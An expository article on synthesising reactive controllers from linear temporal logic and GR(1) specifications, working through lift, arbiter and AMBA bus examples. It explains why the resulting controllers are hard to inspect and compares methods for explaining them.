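# Synthesising controllers from temporal-logic requirements, and why the results are hard to inspect

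## What formal synthesis is and what an inspector would need to see

Formal synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from a mathematical statement of what the system must do. An engineer writes the statement in a temporal logic, a logic for describing how things change over time, and a synthesis tool either returns a controller or reports that none can meet the statement. Researchers have used the method to build bus circuits, device drivers and controllers for mobile robots. The procedure guarantees that the controller meets the statement, so researchers call the results correct by construction.

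The systems in question are reactive, meaning that they keep exchanging signals with their surroundings for as long as they run. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, contrasts them with programs that read some data, compute a result and stop. At each step, a reactive system reads inputs, such as a button or a distance sensor, and chooses outputs, such as a motor command. The environment is everything that sets the inputs, including people. A requirement is one formula that the controller must satisfy, and the specification combines all the requirements with the engineer's assumptions about the environment. The controller must satisfy the specification on every sequence of inputs that those assumptions allow, including the one a malicious opponent would pick.

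### Requirements in linear temporal logic

Requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the lab". Connectives (and, or, not, if–then) combine these statements, and a few temporal operators specify when they hold. The explanations of the operators below follow *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), which uses the example of a robot patrolling an office floor.

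| Operator | Written | True now if | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following step | the robot's next stop is the meeting room |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | the robot stays on the charger until its battery is full |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later step | the robot will get to the lab sooner or later |
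| always | G p | p holds now and at every later step | the robot never leaves wifi range |

Most useful requirements nest these operators. GF p means that p recurs forever, as when the robot must keep visiting the kitchen. FG p means that from some point on, p always holds. G(p → F q) means that every request p eventually gets a response q.

The formula G(p → F q) requires that every request p is eventually followed by an answer q, but it sets no deadline. A controller that answers a request after a thousand years satisfies it. No finite observation can reveal a violation, because the answer might still come. Requirements of this sort are called liveness properties. A violation of a safety property, such as "never leave wifi range", occurs at a definite moment and can be observed then.

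### Synthesis as a game

Consider a lift door. The environment controls one input, c, which is true at any step when somebody presses the call button. The controller sets one output, d, which is true when the door is open. There is one requirement, that the door must open one step after a call:

G(c → X d)

We can treat this as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment picks a value for c, the controller answers with a value for d, and play goes on forever. The controller wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history so far, and it is winning if the controller wins every play in which it follows the rule. For the lift, a winning strategy is easy to find: remember whether anyone pressed the button at the last step, and open the door if they did. This rule is the controller,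 and it needs one bit of memory. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, describes a strategy in this setting as a formal blueprint for the real device.

A specification is realisable if at least one controller satisfies it against every permitted environment, that is, if the controller has a winning strategy. Sensible requirements can be unrealisable. Suppose the environment also controls m, which is true while the lift is moving, and the engineer adds the requirement G(m → ¬d), that the door must be shut while the lift is moving. Many sequences satisfy both requirements, but the environment can press the button at one step and set the lift moving at the next, when the door would have to be both open and shut.

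A tool detects this by working backwards. It starts with the set of all positions in which no requirement is broken. It then makes a pass through the set, keeping only the positions from which the controller can answer every possible input from the environment and stay inside the set. It repeats this pass until it removes nothing more. In the lift game, the first pass removes every position in which somebody is pressing the button, because the environment can follow the press with motion. The second pass removes all the rest, because the environment can press the button at any time. The set is now empty, so the specification is unrealisable. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) build their whole algorithm from this operation in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, nesting it in several layers to handle liveness.

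The engineer can repair the specification by weakening a requirement or by adding an environment assumption, a condition on the inputs under which the controller's guarantees hold. Here it is enough to assume G(c → X ¬m), which means that the lift never moves in the step after a call. With this assumption, the first pass removes nothing and the one-bit controller wins again. But Bloem and colleagues warn that a controller from their algorithm can behave arbitrarily as soon as the environment breaks an assumption. If a motor fault moves the lift just after a call, the one-bit controller opens the door while the lift is moving, without violating its specification.

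Some unrealisable specifications contain no conflict between requirements. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) gave a small example that "requires clairvoyance". The lift version is a door that must be open exactly when someone is going to press the button at the next step. This requirement is consistent, but no machine can meet it. Whether a specification is realisable can also depend on who moves first in each round. Bloem and colleagues let the environment move first, so a controller can keep a door open exactly while the button is down by copying the button. In Finkbeiner's version of the game, the system moves first, and the same requirement is impossible to meet because the environment can look at the door and do the opposite.

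### From Church's problem to GR(1)

Before LTL existed, the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a circuit's inputs, outputs and required behaviour, decides whether a suitable circuit exists, and builds it if so. Finkbeiner dates the problem to 1957, Pnueli to 1965. In 1969, J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it by treating it as an infinite game, and Michael Rabin solved it using automata that run on infinite trees. Both solutions used a logic older and more expressive than LTL, and the running time grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

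LTL reduced the computation needed for synthesis, but the problem remained demanding. Around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson separately extracted programs from temporal formulas by searching for a model that satisfied the formula. Pnueli objected that these programs are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. In 1989 he and Roni Rosner required the controller to satisfy its specification whatever the environment does, and showed that synthesis from LTL then takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

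The two exponentials come from two translations. The first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run passes through a marked state infinitely often. The automaton may have several possible runs on the same sequence, but a game must have one definite position after each move. A second translation therefore makes the automaton deterministic, and its size can grow exponentially again. A bound of the form 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the formula, passes four billion at n = 5. No general method can avoid doubly exponential growth in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Pnueli recalled that the result put people off the subject for a long time.

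The synthesised controller may be large. Finkbeiner notes that the theoretical bound on the size of the smallest controller for an LTL specification is also doubly exponential, although the specifications people write in practice often have reasonably small controllers. A tool may not find a small controller even when one exists, and an inspector has to work with the one it finds.

The way round the cost was to ask for less. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose core is a formula of this shape:

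(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p is a condition that the environment should bring about again and again, and each q is a goal that the controller must then reach again and again. The engineer may also add conditions on the starting state and rules for how the state may change from one step to the next. Bloem and colleagues show that a tool can solve the game in a number of operations proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states and each operation handles a whole set of states at once. Finkbeiner points out that this bound is polynomial in the size of the game arena, which is typically exponential in the size of its logical description. For example, twenty true-or-false variables already make about a million states.

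The solution also determines the controller's form. The controller keeps a counter and works towards q₁, then q₂ and so on, starting over after the last goal. Because the formula is an implication, the controller can also win by holding the play in a region where one of the p conditions never comes true again. A robot whose guarantees assume that people keep clearing the corridor could in principle satisfy its specification by standing where it blocks their way out. An inspector told only that the controller is "correct" would not know which way it wins.

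Bloem and colleagues illustrate the GR(1) fragment with a lift that serves n floors. Their requirements include a rule that the lift may not go up unless somebody has pressed a button, and a goal that, infinitely often, either some button is pressed or the lift is at the first floor. Together these make an idle lift come down and park, but no single formula states this, so a reader has to combine the two to see it. The request-and-response pattern G(p → F q) does not fit GR(1) directly, so the engineer adds a variable that is true while a request is waiting and requires it to be false infinitely often. Anyone who reads the specification later has to understand this extra variable too.

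### From a floor plan to a finite model

LTL formulas describe discrete steps, but a physical robot moves continuously. Synthesis therefore uses a discrete abstraction, a finite model that stands in for the physical system. Tumova and colleagues cut their floor plan along every line where the truth of some statement changes: the boundaries of the rooms, the edge of an epoxy floor, and the circle that marks wifi range. Each cell becomes a state, labelled with the statements that are true there, and an arrow joins two states if the robot can drive from one cell to the other. Their example has ten states. A planning program then searches this graph for a route that satisfies the formula, typically a finite path followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. If people or disturbances can interfere, the search becomes a game again. Ordinary motion control moves the robot along each arrow.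 The proof covers the graph, so it holds for the robot only if every arrow corresponds to a movement the robot can actually make, and Tumova and colleagues list perfect models of robot and environment among the assumptions that fail in practice. Finer cells describe the floor more faithfully but make the model larger.

### The black-box problem

By 2019, synthesis tools had existed for about a decade, but hardly anyone outside research used them. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, attribute much of this reluctance to the controllers the tools produce. They say developers cannot follow a synthesised controller's structure or trace it back to a mistake in the specification, and that the controller is hard to explore by hand. The black-box problem is the difficulty of learning from a synthesised controller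 what it will do and why. It arises in three tasks that an inspector might want to carry out, which fail for different reasons.

One part of inspection is reading the controller, which means following what it will do from any state on any input. For the lift door, this takes a sentence. Larger controllers are harder to read because of their number of states and the way they are encoded. Tools commonly store a controller as a circuit or as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph of yes-or-no tests on individual bits. Kress-Gazit and Torfah observe that programs can process these forms easily, but that the forms do not mirror the functional choices the controller makes. Randour reports a general consensus that simple strategies are better because the resulting controllers are easier to conceive and cheaper to produce and maintain. Engineers therefore have reasons besides trust to want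 a readable controller.

An inspector also needs to know whether a requirement forced a particular output or the tool chose it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a test for this, which is to change the output in that state and check whether the controller then violates the specification. In the one-bit lift controller, the door is open after a call, and shutting it would violate the first requirement. The door is shut while the lift moves, and opening it would violate the second. The door is also shut when the lift stands still and nobody has called, but opening it then would violate no requirement, so the tool chose that output. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest that tools should deliver this information with every controller, for instance as a skeleton, a version of the machine in which each output is marked true, false or open.

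Tracing is harder when choices depend on one another. One free choice can force later ones, so an output that looks compulsory may be so only because of an earlier choice by the tool. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a cause for such cases. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) adds an approach in which users choose the definition that suits the kind of explanation they want, which suggests that "why did it do that?" does not yet have one agreed formal meaning.

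The remaining task is to check that the requirements match what the user wanted. No algorithm can complete this check, because what the user wanted is in the user's head. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it is correct in the user's view, and they add that completeness cannot be formalised for the same reason. Tools do catch requirements that are too strong, because the game then has no winning strategy. They don't catch requirements that are too weak, so synthesis appears to succeed even though the problem is underspecified.

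The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues contains a formula that doesn't match its intended meaning. They explain that the patrolling robot is to avoid the epoxy floor, but the formula, as printed, ends with ¬G epoxy, which means only that the robot is not *always* on the epoxy floor. The robot starts at the charger, in a cell without the epoxy label, so it satisfies this clause before it moves and may then drive over the epoxy any number of times. Avoidance would be G ¬epoxy. This is surely a slip, by people who teach the subject, and a synthesis tool would accept the formula without reporting an error.

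Bloem and colleagues worry less about such errors. In their experience, a mistake in the specification is obvious immediately, because either the specification becomes unrealisable or the resulting system behaves nonsensically, and the hard part is finding the cause. That may well be true for experts who run their design against other components and know how it should behave. It seems less safe to assume for the error in the epoxy clause, which would be noticed only if the planner's route happened to cross that floor.

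### Whether a proven controller needs a reader

Kress-Gazit and Torfah themselves raise the objection that synthesis may only need to give users correct controllers. There are good reasons to think so. Pnueli opened his 2006 talk by asking why anyone should verify a program if a tool can synthesise one that is correct by construction. Reading thousands of lines of generated code to check that it meets its requirements is a less reliable way to establish what a theorem already guarantees. Similarly, programmers do not read the machine code their compilers produce.

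They reply that the controller is correct only relative to the specification, so it can be no better than the specification, and that people need to understand the synthesised controller to write good requirements. The comparison with compilers also fails, because a compiler starts from a program that already mostly determines what happens on each input. The lift specification does not determine whether the door should stand open or shut when nobody is waiting, so the tool fixes one of the two without reporting which.

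None of this makes it worth reading a controller just to re-check the proof. An engineer would not need to read the controller at all if she could establish from the requirements alone that they capture what she wants, and Bloem and colleagues come fairly close to that position. They found their specification short, readable and easy to modify, and expected a newcomer to learn more from it than from hand-written hardware code. They conceded that the synthesised gates were too complicated to modify easily by hand. But requirements include only what their author thought to demand. None of them covers the idle lift door, so to find out what it does, somebody has to look at the controller or a skeleton of it, or run the controller and watch.

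## A two-client arbiter and the choices its requirements leave open

An arbiter is a control unit that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource, such as a bus on a chip. Researchers in synthesis use it as their standard small example. A two-client arbiter has two inputs, r₁ and r₂, which are true while client 1 or client 2 is requesting the resource, and two outputs, g₁ and g₂, with which it grants the resource. Kress-Gazit and Torfah specify its behaviour in three formulas:

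- G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂)
- G(r₁ → F g₁)
- G(r₂ → F g₂)

The top formula forbids two grants at once. The other two require that each client's requests eventually lead to a grant.

Very different controllers satisfy this specification. One grants the resource only when a client asks, and if both ask at once, it serves client 1 first and client 2 as soon as client 1 has finished. Another has just two states and ignores its inputs, alternating grants between client 1 and client 2 forever. No request waits longer than one step and there are never two grants at once, so this controller is also correct by construction. But it grants the resource to clients that never asked for it, which few users would want. The three formulas are therefore underspecified, meaning that they permit controllers their author would reject. Even the first controller gives client 1 a priority that nobody requested, and a user who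 dislikes this has to add a requirement about simultaneous requests.

Adding the right requirement is harder than it looks. To rule out the alternating controller, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the implication with an equivalence, G(r₁ ↔ F g₁), and likewise for client 2. No controller can satisfy this formula as printed. Suppose client 1 makes no request at the first step but makes one at the second. The formula then forbids any grant to client 1 from the first step onwards, but also requires one at the second step or later. A synthesis tool would at least report this error, because the specification becomes unrealisable.

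Another repair in the same survey errs in the opposite direction, and no tool would report it. The survey adds an input a, which is true when the resource is accessible, and a rule that the arbiter may grant nothing while a is false. The environment can now defeat every controller by sending one request and keeping a false forever. Tools can locate such a conflict by finding an unrealisable core, a subset of the requirements that is unrealisable on its own. Here there are two minimal cores, each pairing one client's response formula with the access rule. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that an environment which withholds access forever may not be realistic, so the engineer could assume GF a, that access keeps coming back, and the specification becomes realisable. They also offer a weaker response formula, which needs no such assumption:

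G(r₁ → ((¬a ∨ g₂) W g₁))

The operator W, weak until, means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The formula is meant to give client 1 its grant as soon as the resource is accessible and client 2 isn't using it. But a controller that reads a before it sets its outputs, and grants client 2 whenever the resource is accessible, satisfies both this formula and the matching formula for client 2 while client 1 waits forever.

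### Four states for two clients, fifteen for three

Kress-Gazit and Torfah print two programs for the two-client arbiter side by side. The hand-written one loops forever over two tests: if r₁ is true, output g₁; if r₂ is true, output g₂. The other comes from Acacia+, a tool that synthesises controllers from LTL. It keeps a numbered state, and each state fixes one grant and a list of tests that pick the next state. In words, the program is this:

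| State | Grants | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | client 1 | 1 if both clients request, 2 if only client 2 does, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | client 2 | 3 if both clients request, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | client 2 | always 0 |
| 3 | client 1 | 1 if both clients request, otherwise 0 |

Four states are few enough to read by hand, and some of what they do is odd. Every state grants the resource to a client, so this program, too, makes unrequested grants, and client 1 holds the resource when neither client wants it. Two of the states are unnecessary. If we merge state 3 into state 0 and state 1 into state 2, we get a controller that grants client 1 until client 2 asks, grants client 2 for one step, and then returns to client 1. This smaller controller satisfies all three formulas.

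The program can also lose a request. If both clients request for two steps, it moves from state 0 through 1 to 3. If client 2 alone then requests for one step, and nobody requests after that, the program returns to state 0 and grants client 1 forever, so client 2's last request is never granted. The survey doesn't show the program's specification, but the most likely explanation is an environment assumption that a client keeps requesting until it gets a grant. Client 1 breaks that assumption by requesting while client 2 has the resource and withdrawing just as its own turn comes, after which the controller no longer has to grant any request. The hand-written program relies on a similar assumption, since it misses a request that comes and goes while it is serving the other client. But a reader who has only the Acacia+ program can't tell whether the lost request results from an assumption or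 a bug.

With a third client, the hand-written program gains one more test. The Acacia+ program grows to fifteen states, five granting each client. They are numbered 0 to 14, and the numbers don't indicate what each state stands for. From state 0 alone, the program distinguishes seven combinations of requests, six of which lead to different new states.

The growth occurs because the state number of such a machine must encode everything about the past that the controller uses, which here means who had the last turn and which clients are waiting. Each extra client doubles the number of possible sets of waiting clients and adds another possible holder of the resource. The hand-written program stores none of this, because its position in the loop marks whose turn it is and it reads each request line only when the loop reaches that client.

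The formulas did not require that much memory, though. A three-state controller that grants each client in turn would satisfy the three-client version, and Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) report in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* that the smallest controllers for four, five and six clients have four, five and six states. Some of the fifteen states in Acacia+'s controller are duplicates. States 3, 8 and 9 give the same grant and have the same successors, and the same is true of states 2 and 7, and of states 11 and 13. Merging these makes states 4 and 5 identical as well, and merging those two leaves ten states.

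Other growth is unavoidable once the requirements become stricter. A rule against unrequested grants brings the arbiter closer to what people want, but it also leaves more states to read. The arbiter can no longer serve everyone in rotation and has to remember who is waiting, so the smallest controllers that Baumeister and colleagues found under this rule have four states for two clients and eight for three.

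### Marking what the tool chose

The formulas leave so much open that an inspector would like to know which parts of a controller they determined. The test from the previous section, known as coverage, changes one output in one state. A value is covered if changing it falsifies the specification. In the request-answering controller, both grants are false in the starting state. Setting g₁ to true there breaks no requirement, so the original value is not covered, and Kress-Gazit and Torfah attribute that value to the tool.

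The alternating controller does much better on this test, with a perfect score, even though its outputs don't depend on the clients' requests. It has two states with two outputs each, and all four values are covered. If we remove either grant, one client never gets the resource, and if we add either missing grant, both clients hold it at once. The score is perfect because the test changes only one value at a time, whereas swapping both grants together would give another correct controller. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a variant based on causality, which changes values in several states together to find out which choices depend on which. In the alternating controller, granting client 1 first forces the grant to client 2 in the other state.

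Vacuity is a better test for ignored inputs. A controller satisfies its specification non-vacuously if it satisfies the specification but no stronger version of it. GF g₁ is stronger than G(r₁ → F g₁) because it requires client 1 to receive grants infinitely often, whether or not it requests them. The alternating controller also satisfies GF g₁, so client 1's requests don't affect its behaviour. By the same test, Acacia+'s two-client program responds to requests from client 2, which gets no grants without them, but ignores requests from client 1, which keeps getting grants regardless.

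*Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) builds this test into synthesis. Besides satisfying the specification on every run, the controller must have at least one "interesting witness" for each strengthening, a run that satisfies the original formula but not the stronger one. For the arbiter, that could be a run in which client 1 stops making requests and its grants stop too. Requiring one such run is a weak condition, since a controller could still alternate grants regardless of requests on every input sequence except one. The tool can therefore keep adding witnesses to a controller that already passes, and the user decides when the system reflects the intent, which again requires understanding what the controller does.

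Finkbeiner and Torfah (2018), in *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems*, analyse the specification itself. Their skeletons mark an output true or false only where the specification forces that value, and open everywhere else. They give algorithms for checking a proposed skeleton and for constructing one by learning. For the three arbiter formulas on their own, every output is open everywhere, because no request has a deadline. At every step the arbiter may grant client 1 or hold back, and the same is true for client 2. The marks also cannot express that the formulas forbid both outputs from being true at the same step.

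A skeleton for one particular controller can be more useful. Kress-Gazit and Torfah draw one for the request-answering arbiter, keeping its states and putting question marks on the outputs of the starting state and on the decision to serve client 1 first. An engineer could see from it that the priority came from the tool rather than the requirements, and where another requirement might go. Of the methods in this group, this comes closest to giving an inspector a usable answer, at least for a controller small enough to draw.

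### Explaining a controller by repairing it

Baumeister and colleagues explain a controller by showing how it was built. Their tool synthesises a controller for some of the requirements, then adds the others one at a time, changing the controller as little as possible after each addition. For every change, it produces a counterexample trace, a run in which the previous version of the controller violates the specification.

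Their worked example starts from the alternating arbiter and adds the rule against unrequested grants. For each client i (they number the clients 0 and 1, here 1 and 2) the rule is:

(rᵢ R ¬gᵢ) ∧ G(gᵢ → rᵢ ∨ X(rᵢ R ¬gᵢ))

The release operator R is the dual of until. The formula p R q means that q holds up to and including the step at which p first holds, or forever if p never does. The part before the ∧ forbids grants to a client that has not yet made a request. The rest requires that, at any grant, either the client is still requesting or the arbiter afterwards withholds grants to that client until a new request comes. This formula is harder to read than the three original formulas together, although the rule it expresses can be stated in one sentence.

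Call the two states of the alternating arbiter A, which grants client 1, and B, which grants client 2. The tool may use up to four states, so two more, C and D, are available but unreachable at the start. It makes five changes:

| | Run that violates the specification | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody requests, but the arbiter grants both clients in turn. | A no longer grants anyone. |
| 2 | Nobody requests, but client 2 still gets a grant at every other step. | Without requests, the arbiter stays in A. |
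| 3 | Client 1 requests at every step, but only client 2 gets grants. | A request from client 1 alone leads from A to C, which grants client 1. |
| 4 | Both clients request together, but only client 2 gets a grant. | Simultaneous requests lead from A to D, from which the arbiter serves both. |
| 5 | Client 1 requests while client 2 has its grant, and never gets one. | A request from client 1 leads from B to C, not back to A. |

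The finished arbiter satisfies all the requirements and stays in A while neither client is making a request. The method works well for a controller this size because each run is short enough for a reader to replay by hand and see that the old arbiter misbehaved.

The order of events is less intuitive because the first change stopped client 1's regular grants, breaking a requirement that the alternating arbiter had satisfied. Changes 3, 4 and 5 all deal with the consequences. The counterexamples justify changing the previous version, but they don't explain why the tool picked this repair rather than another. They also don't expose every remaining choice. The fourth run shows that both clients need service, but the requirements still don't determine which goes first. The tool decides this when it fills in D, but the explanation doesn't mark the choice with a question mark, as a skeleton would.

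The fifth change also shows how easily a careful reader can get confused. Its target has to be C, but Baumeister and colleagues name D in their introduction and figure, and C in a later example. Both clients are waiting when the arbiter moves from A to D, so D must lead to a grant for client 2. After B, client 2 has just had its grant, and the new rule forbids another unless it is asking again. A program that checked the printed changes would find this error immediately. Even with only four states, a person has to keep track of what each one stands for to find it.

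### Minimal repairs, explanations and their cost

The method defines an operation as a change to one state that either alters its outputs or redirects its outgoing transitions to a new target for a chosen set of inputs. A repair is a set of operations that makes the controller satisfy the specification and gives the same result in any order. It is a minimal repair if no other repair has fewer operations. A run justifies a set of operations if it violates the specification and the controller could produce it before those operations but not after them. The justification is minimal if no smaller subset of the operations would have removed the run. An explanation splits a minimal repair into a sequence of steps and pairs each step with a run that minimally justifies it, given the controller that the earlier steps produced.

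Baumeister and colleagues prove that every minimal repair has an explanation. As long as the controller violates the specification, it has a violating run. The complete repair removes that run, so the smallest part of the repair that removes it can be the next step of the explanation. The process repeats until no violating run remains. A minimal repair has no unused operations at that point, because the ones already used would otherwise form a smaller repair.

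A step sometimes needs more than one operation. The paper gives a three-state example in which the controller has to produce an output at the third time step if no request ever comes. Reaching the state with that output requires redirecting two transitions, and redirecting only one of them doesn't remove the bad run. A change can also have more than one explanation. A run in which client 2 requests at every other time step would justify the first change to the arbiter just as well as the run in which nobody requests.

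To find a minimal repair, the tool uses a Boolean formula to express whether a correct controller exists within k operations of the current one. It gives the formula to a satisfiability solver and uses binary search to find the smallest k. The time needed for a given k grows polynomially with the number of states and exponentially with k. A separate bounded model checker then looks for a violating run. The tool drops the operations one at a time, restoring any that are needed to eliminate the run, until it has a minimal step.

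The evaluation used 27 pairs of specifications, each an initial and an extended version. They covered arbiters, load balancers, parts of a standard on-chip bus called AMBA, pieces of network protocols, and a family built to test scaling. For each pair, the prototype synthesised a controller for the initial specification, repaired it to meet the extended one, and explained the repair. For comparison, the conventional tool BoSy, which searches for a controller with a given number of states, synthesised a controller for the extended specification from scratch, without an explanation. Both tools received the smallest sufficient number of states and had two hours.

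| Extension | States before and after | Operations | BoSy, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-client arbiter, adding the rule against unrequested grants | 2 → 4 | 10 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| arbiter with that rule, two to three clients | 4 → 8 | 19 | 26 s | 288 s |
| AMBA encoder, four to six clients | 4 → 6 | 22 | 6 s | 973 s |
| receiver in the alternating bit protocol, two to three bits | 4 → 8 | 13 | 3 s | 327 s |
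| TCP handshake, two to three clients | 4 → 8 | 17 | 0.6 s | 14 s |
| bit stuffer, pattern length three to four | 7 → 9 | 7 | 0.2 s | 4 s |

The top row is the worked example, with ten operations instead of the illustration's five changes. The prototype also has to fill in C and D, which the illustration provides ready for use, because its spare states start out blank, with no outputs and every transition leading back to the same state.

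Explanation made synthesis between 3 and about 170 times slower on the 20 pairs that finished. Both tools ran out of time on the other seven, which included the extension of the plain arbiter from four clients to eight and all four pairs built on AMBA's arbitration and locking components. Baumeister and colleagues' tool solved everything that BoSy solved, and they expect optimisations from existing tools to help. But a controller that took BoSy 26 seconds has only eight states, so the 2020 version of the method was far from handling controllers that an engineer would call large.

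The length of the explanations seems a more basic problem than the running time. Going from two clients to three produced 19 justified operations, so the reader must follow 19 violating runs to understand a controller with eight states. That controller does have 64 transitions, because three clients can make eight combinations of requests in each state, and the runs at least come in an order with a reason attached to each. But for the AMBA encoder, the tool needed 22 runs to explain a controller with six states.

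The evaluation measures running times and counts operations and justifications, but the paper reports no trial testing whether people understood the controller better after reading an explanation. The five steps seem likely to help with two clients. Testing whether the runs help with three would require giving them to one group of engineers and the state diagram to another, then comparing how well each group answered questions about the controller. Baumeister and colleagues named rich visual feedback and other types of explanation as future work.

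### Invariants, reasons and language models since 2024

Later work has mostly turned from explaining the controller's structure to explaining parts of its behaviour. In 2024 Rüdiger Ehlers published a method for computing invariants that every controller for a given specification must maintain. The work won a Distinguished Paper Award at a formal methods conference, according to TU Clausthal. These invariants hold whichever controller the tool picks, so they show the engineer what her requirements jointly imply. For the plain arbiter there is nothing to find beyond the formulas themselves, because a controller can still satisfy the specification after any history without a double grant.

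*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* starts from one run of a finished controller and an effect that the user wants explained. Its running example is a biased arbiter that can never grant client 2 the resource again once client 1 has made a request. In one run, both clients request at every step but only client 1 receives grants, and the user wants to know why client 2 never gets the resource. A sufficient reason is a set of input events from the run such that every run of the controller that shares those events shows the same effect. It is minimal if no proper subset is also sufficient. Here client 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason by itself, which reveals the arbiter's bias. Contrastive explanations are instead the runs nearest to the given one in which the effect does not occur.

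Some effects have no minimal reason that is a set of events. For example, if client 1 receives infinitely many grants, any infinite set of its requests is a sufficient reason, but removing one request always leaves a smaller sufficient set. The paper therefore also allows properties as reasons, such as GF r₁ ("client 1 requests infinitely often"). It proves that every effect has exactly one minimal reason of this kind, the weakest property of the inputs that guarantees the effect. The tool builds this property by combining the controller with an automaton for the effect and then deleting the outputs.

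The property this construction produces describes all the input sequences on which the controller shows the effect, so, as the paper notes, it no longer depends on the run that puzzled the user. But it may be hard to read, because the tool builds it from the controller and its automaton may be about as large as the controller, or larger. In the paper's trials the automaton had between one and four states and took roughly 12 milliseconds to compute, but the systems were tiny, and the researchers had written each one into the test code by hand. They describe the program as a demonstration, not yet an automated tool. This evaluation, too, consists of running times and automaton sizes.

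A rival line of work uses actual causality, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of which event really brought about an outcome, even where another event would have sufficed. Mishel Carelli, Bernd Finkbeiner and Julian Siber analysed in 2025 how hard such causes are to compute for reactive systems. The actual-causality tool CATS took 20 seconds to check a suspected cause in an arbiter, and the prototype for sufficient reasons took 0.4 seconds. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* warns against treating these times as a contest, since the two tools check different things and sometimes only one of them accepts a proposed cause.

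*Natural Synthesis* (2026) replaces the synthesis algorithm with large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. It prompts a model to translate a temporal-logic specification into Verilog, a hardware description language. If the specification is unrealisable, the model must instead write an environment strategy that defeats every possible system. The model does not have to enumerate states as Acacia+ did, so for an arbiter it might write something closer to the hand-written loop. But its program is not correct by construction, so it has to be checked separately against the formulas. If those are the three at the start of this section, the alternating arbiter would pass.

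## The AMBA bus controller and the size of synthesised circuits

The Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA) is a standard from the chip designer ARM for communication between the parts of a chip. One of its buses, the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), connects up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, with up to 16 slaves, such as memory controllers. Masters start every read or write, slaves respond, and an arbiter decides which master has the bus. In 2007 Roderick Bloem, Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and others synthesised this arbiter from requirements in GR(1). They also synthesised a generalised buffer from IBM, a tutorial design that came with a good specification. According to Bloem and colleagues, earlier work was limited to toy examples. Both designs are now standard test cases for synthesis tools.

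### Fifteen requirements for an arbiter

The AMBA arbiter has a harder job than the two-client arbiter because transfers take time. A master can make a single transfer, a burst of four or a burst of unspecified length, and it can lock the bus so that no other master interrupts. A slave can stretch a transfer by holding the signal HREADY low. Bloem and colleagues describe all this in four assumptions about the masters and slaves and eleven guarantees for the arbiter. Some of them are easy to read:

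| Formula | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GF HREADY | assumption | the slave keeps finishing its transfers |
| G(HLOCK[i] → HBUSREQ[i]) | assumption | master i asks for a lock only while it asks for the bus |
| G(¬HREADY → X ¬START) | guarantee | no access starts right after a step in which the slave was busy |
| GF(¬HBUSREQ[i] ∨ HMASTER = i) | guarantee | again and again, master i either has the bus or isn't asking for it |

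START is one of three auxiliary variables that the specification needed in addition to ARM's signals, and the hand-written arbiter had similar ones. Other requirements needed more translation. To protect a locked burst of four transfers, the arbiter has to count how often HREADY is high. GR(1) cannot express this count directly, so the specification encodes the rule as a six-state automaton and uses a variable to store the current state.

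ARM's standard doesn't specify how the arbiter should choose between masters, so a fixed order of priority would comply. The fairness guarantee in the bottom row is therefore an addition to the standard. Without it, the arbiter would not have to serve any master. The guarantee protects only masters that hold their request continuously. If a master repeatedly drops its request for a single step, the formula is true even if that master never gets the bus.

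The rule against unrequested grants is weaker as printed than as described. For every master except master 0, which has the bus by default, the formula is ¬HGRANT[i] W HBUSREQ[i], with no "always" in front, so it applies only until master i's first request. After that, the arbiter may grant master i the bus without a request from it whenever another master is requesting the bus. The brackets around the formula don't balance, so part of it was probably lost in typesetting.

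ARM's helpdesk read a preliminary version of the specification and very quickly found some errors. Bloem and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that people with no experience in formal methods can understand the requirements. But it fits poorly with their view that mistakes become obvious as soon as one runs the synthesis, because it took an outside reader to find these.

### A hundred times the size of the hand-written arbiter

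Finkbeiner writes that the 2007 work synthesised controllers for up to three masters and that follow-up work handled all 16. In experiments that Bloem and colleagues published in 2011, synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Checking whether the specification was realisable took only a small fraction of that time, and most of the rest went to constructing the strategy.

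With one master, the synthesised circuit is about as large as the hand-written one. The hand-written circuit hardly grows as masters are added, but by ten masters the synthesised one is about a hundred times larger. Part of the difficulty is that each master adds a request line, a lock line and a grant line, which together multiply the number of possible states by eight. Each master also adds a goal, because the fairness guarantee applies to every master separately.

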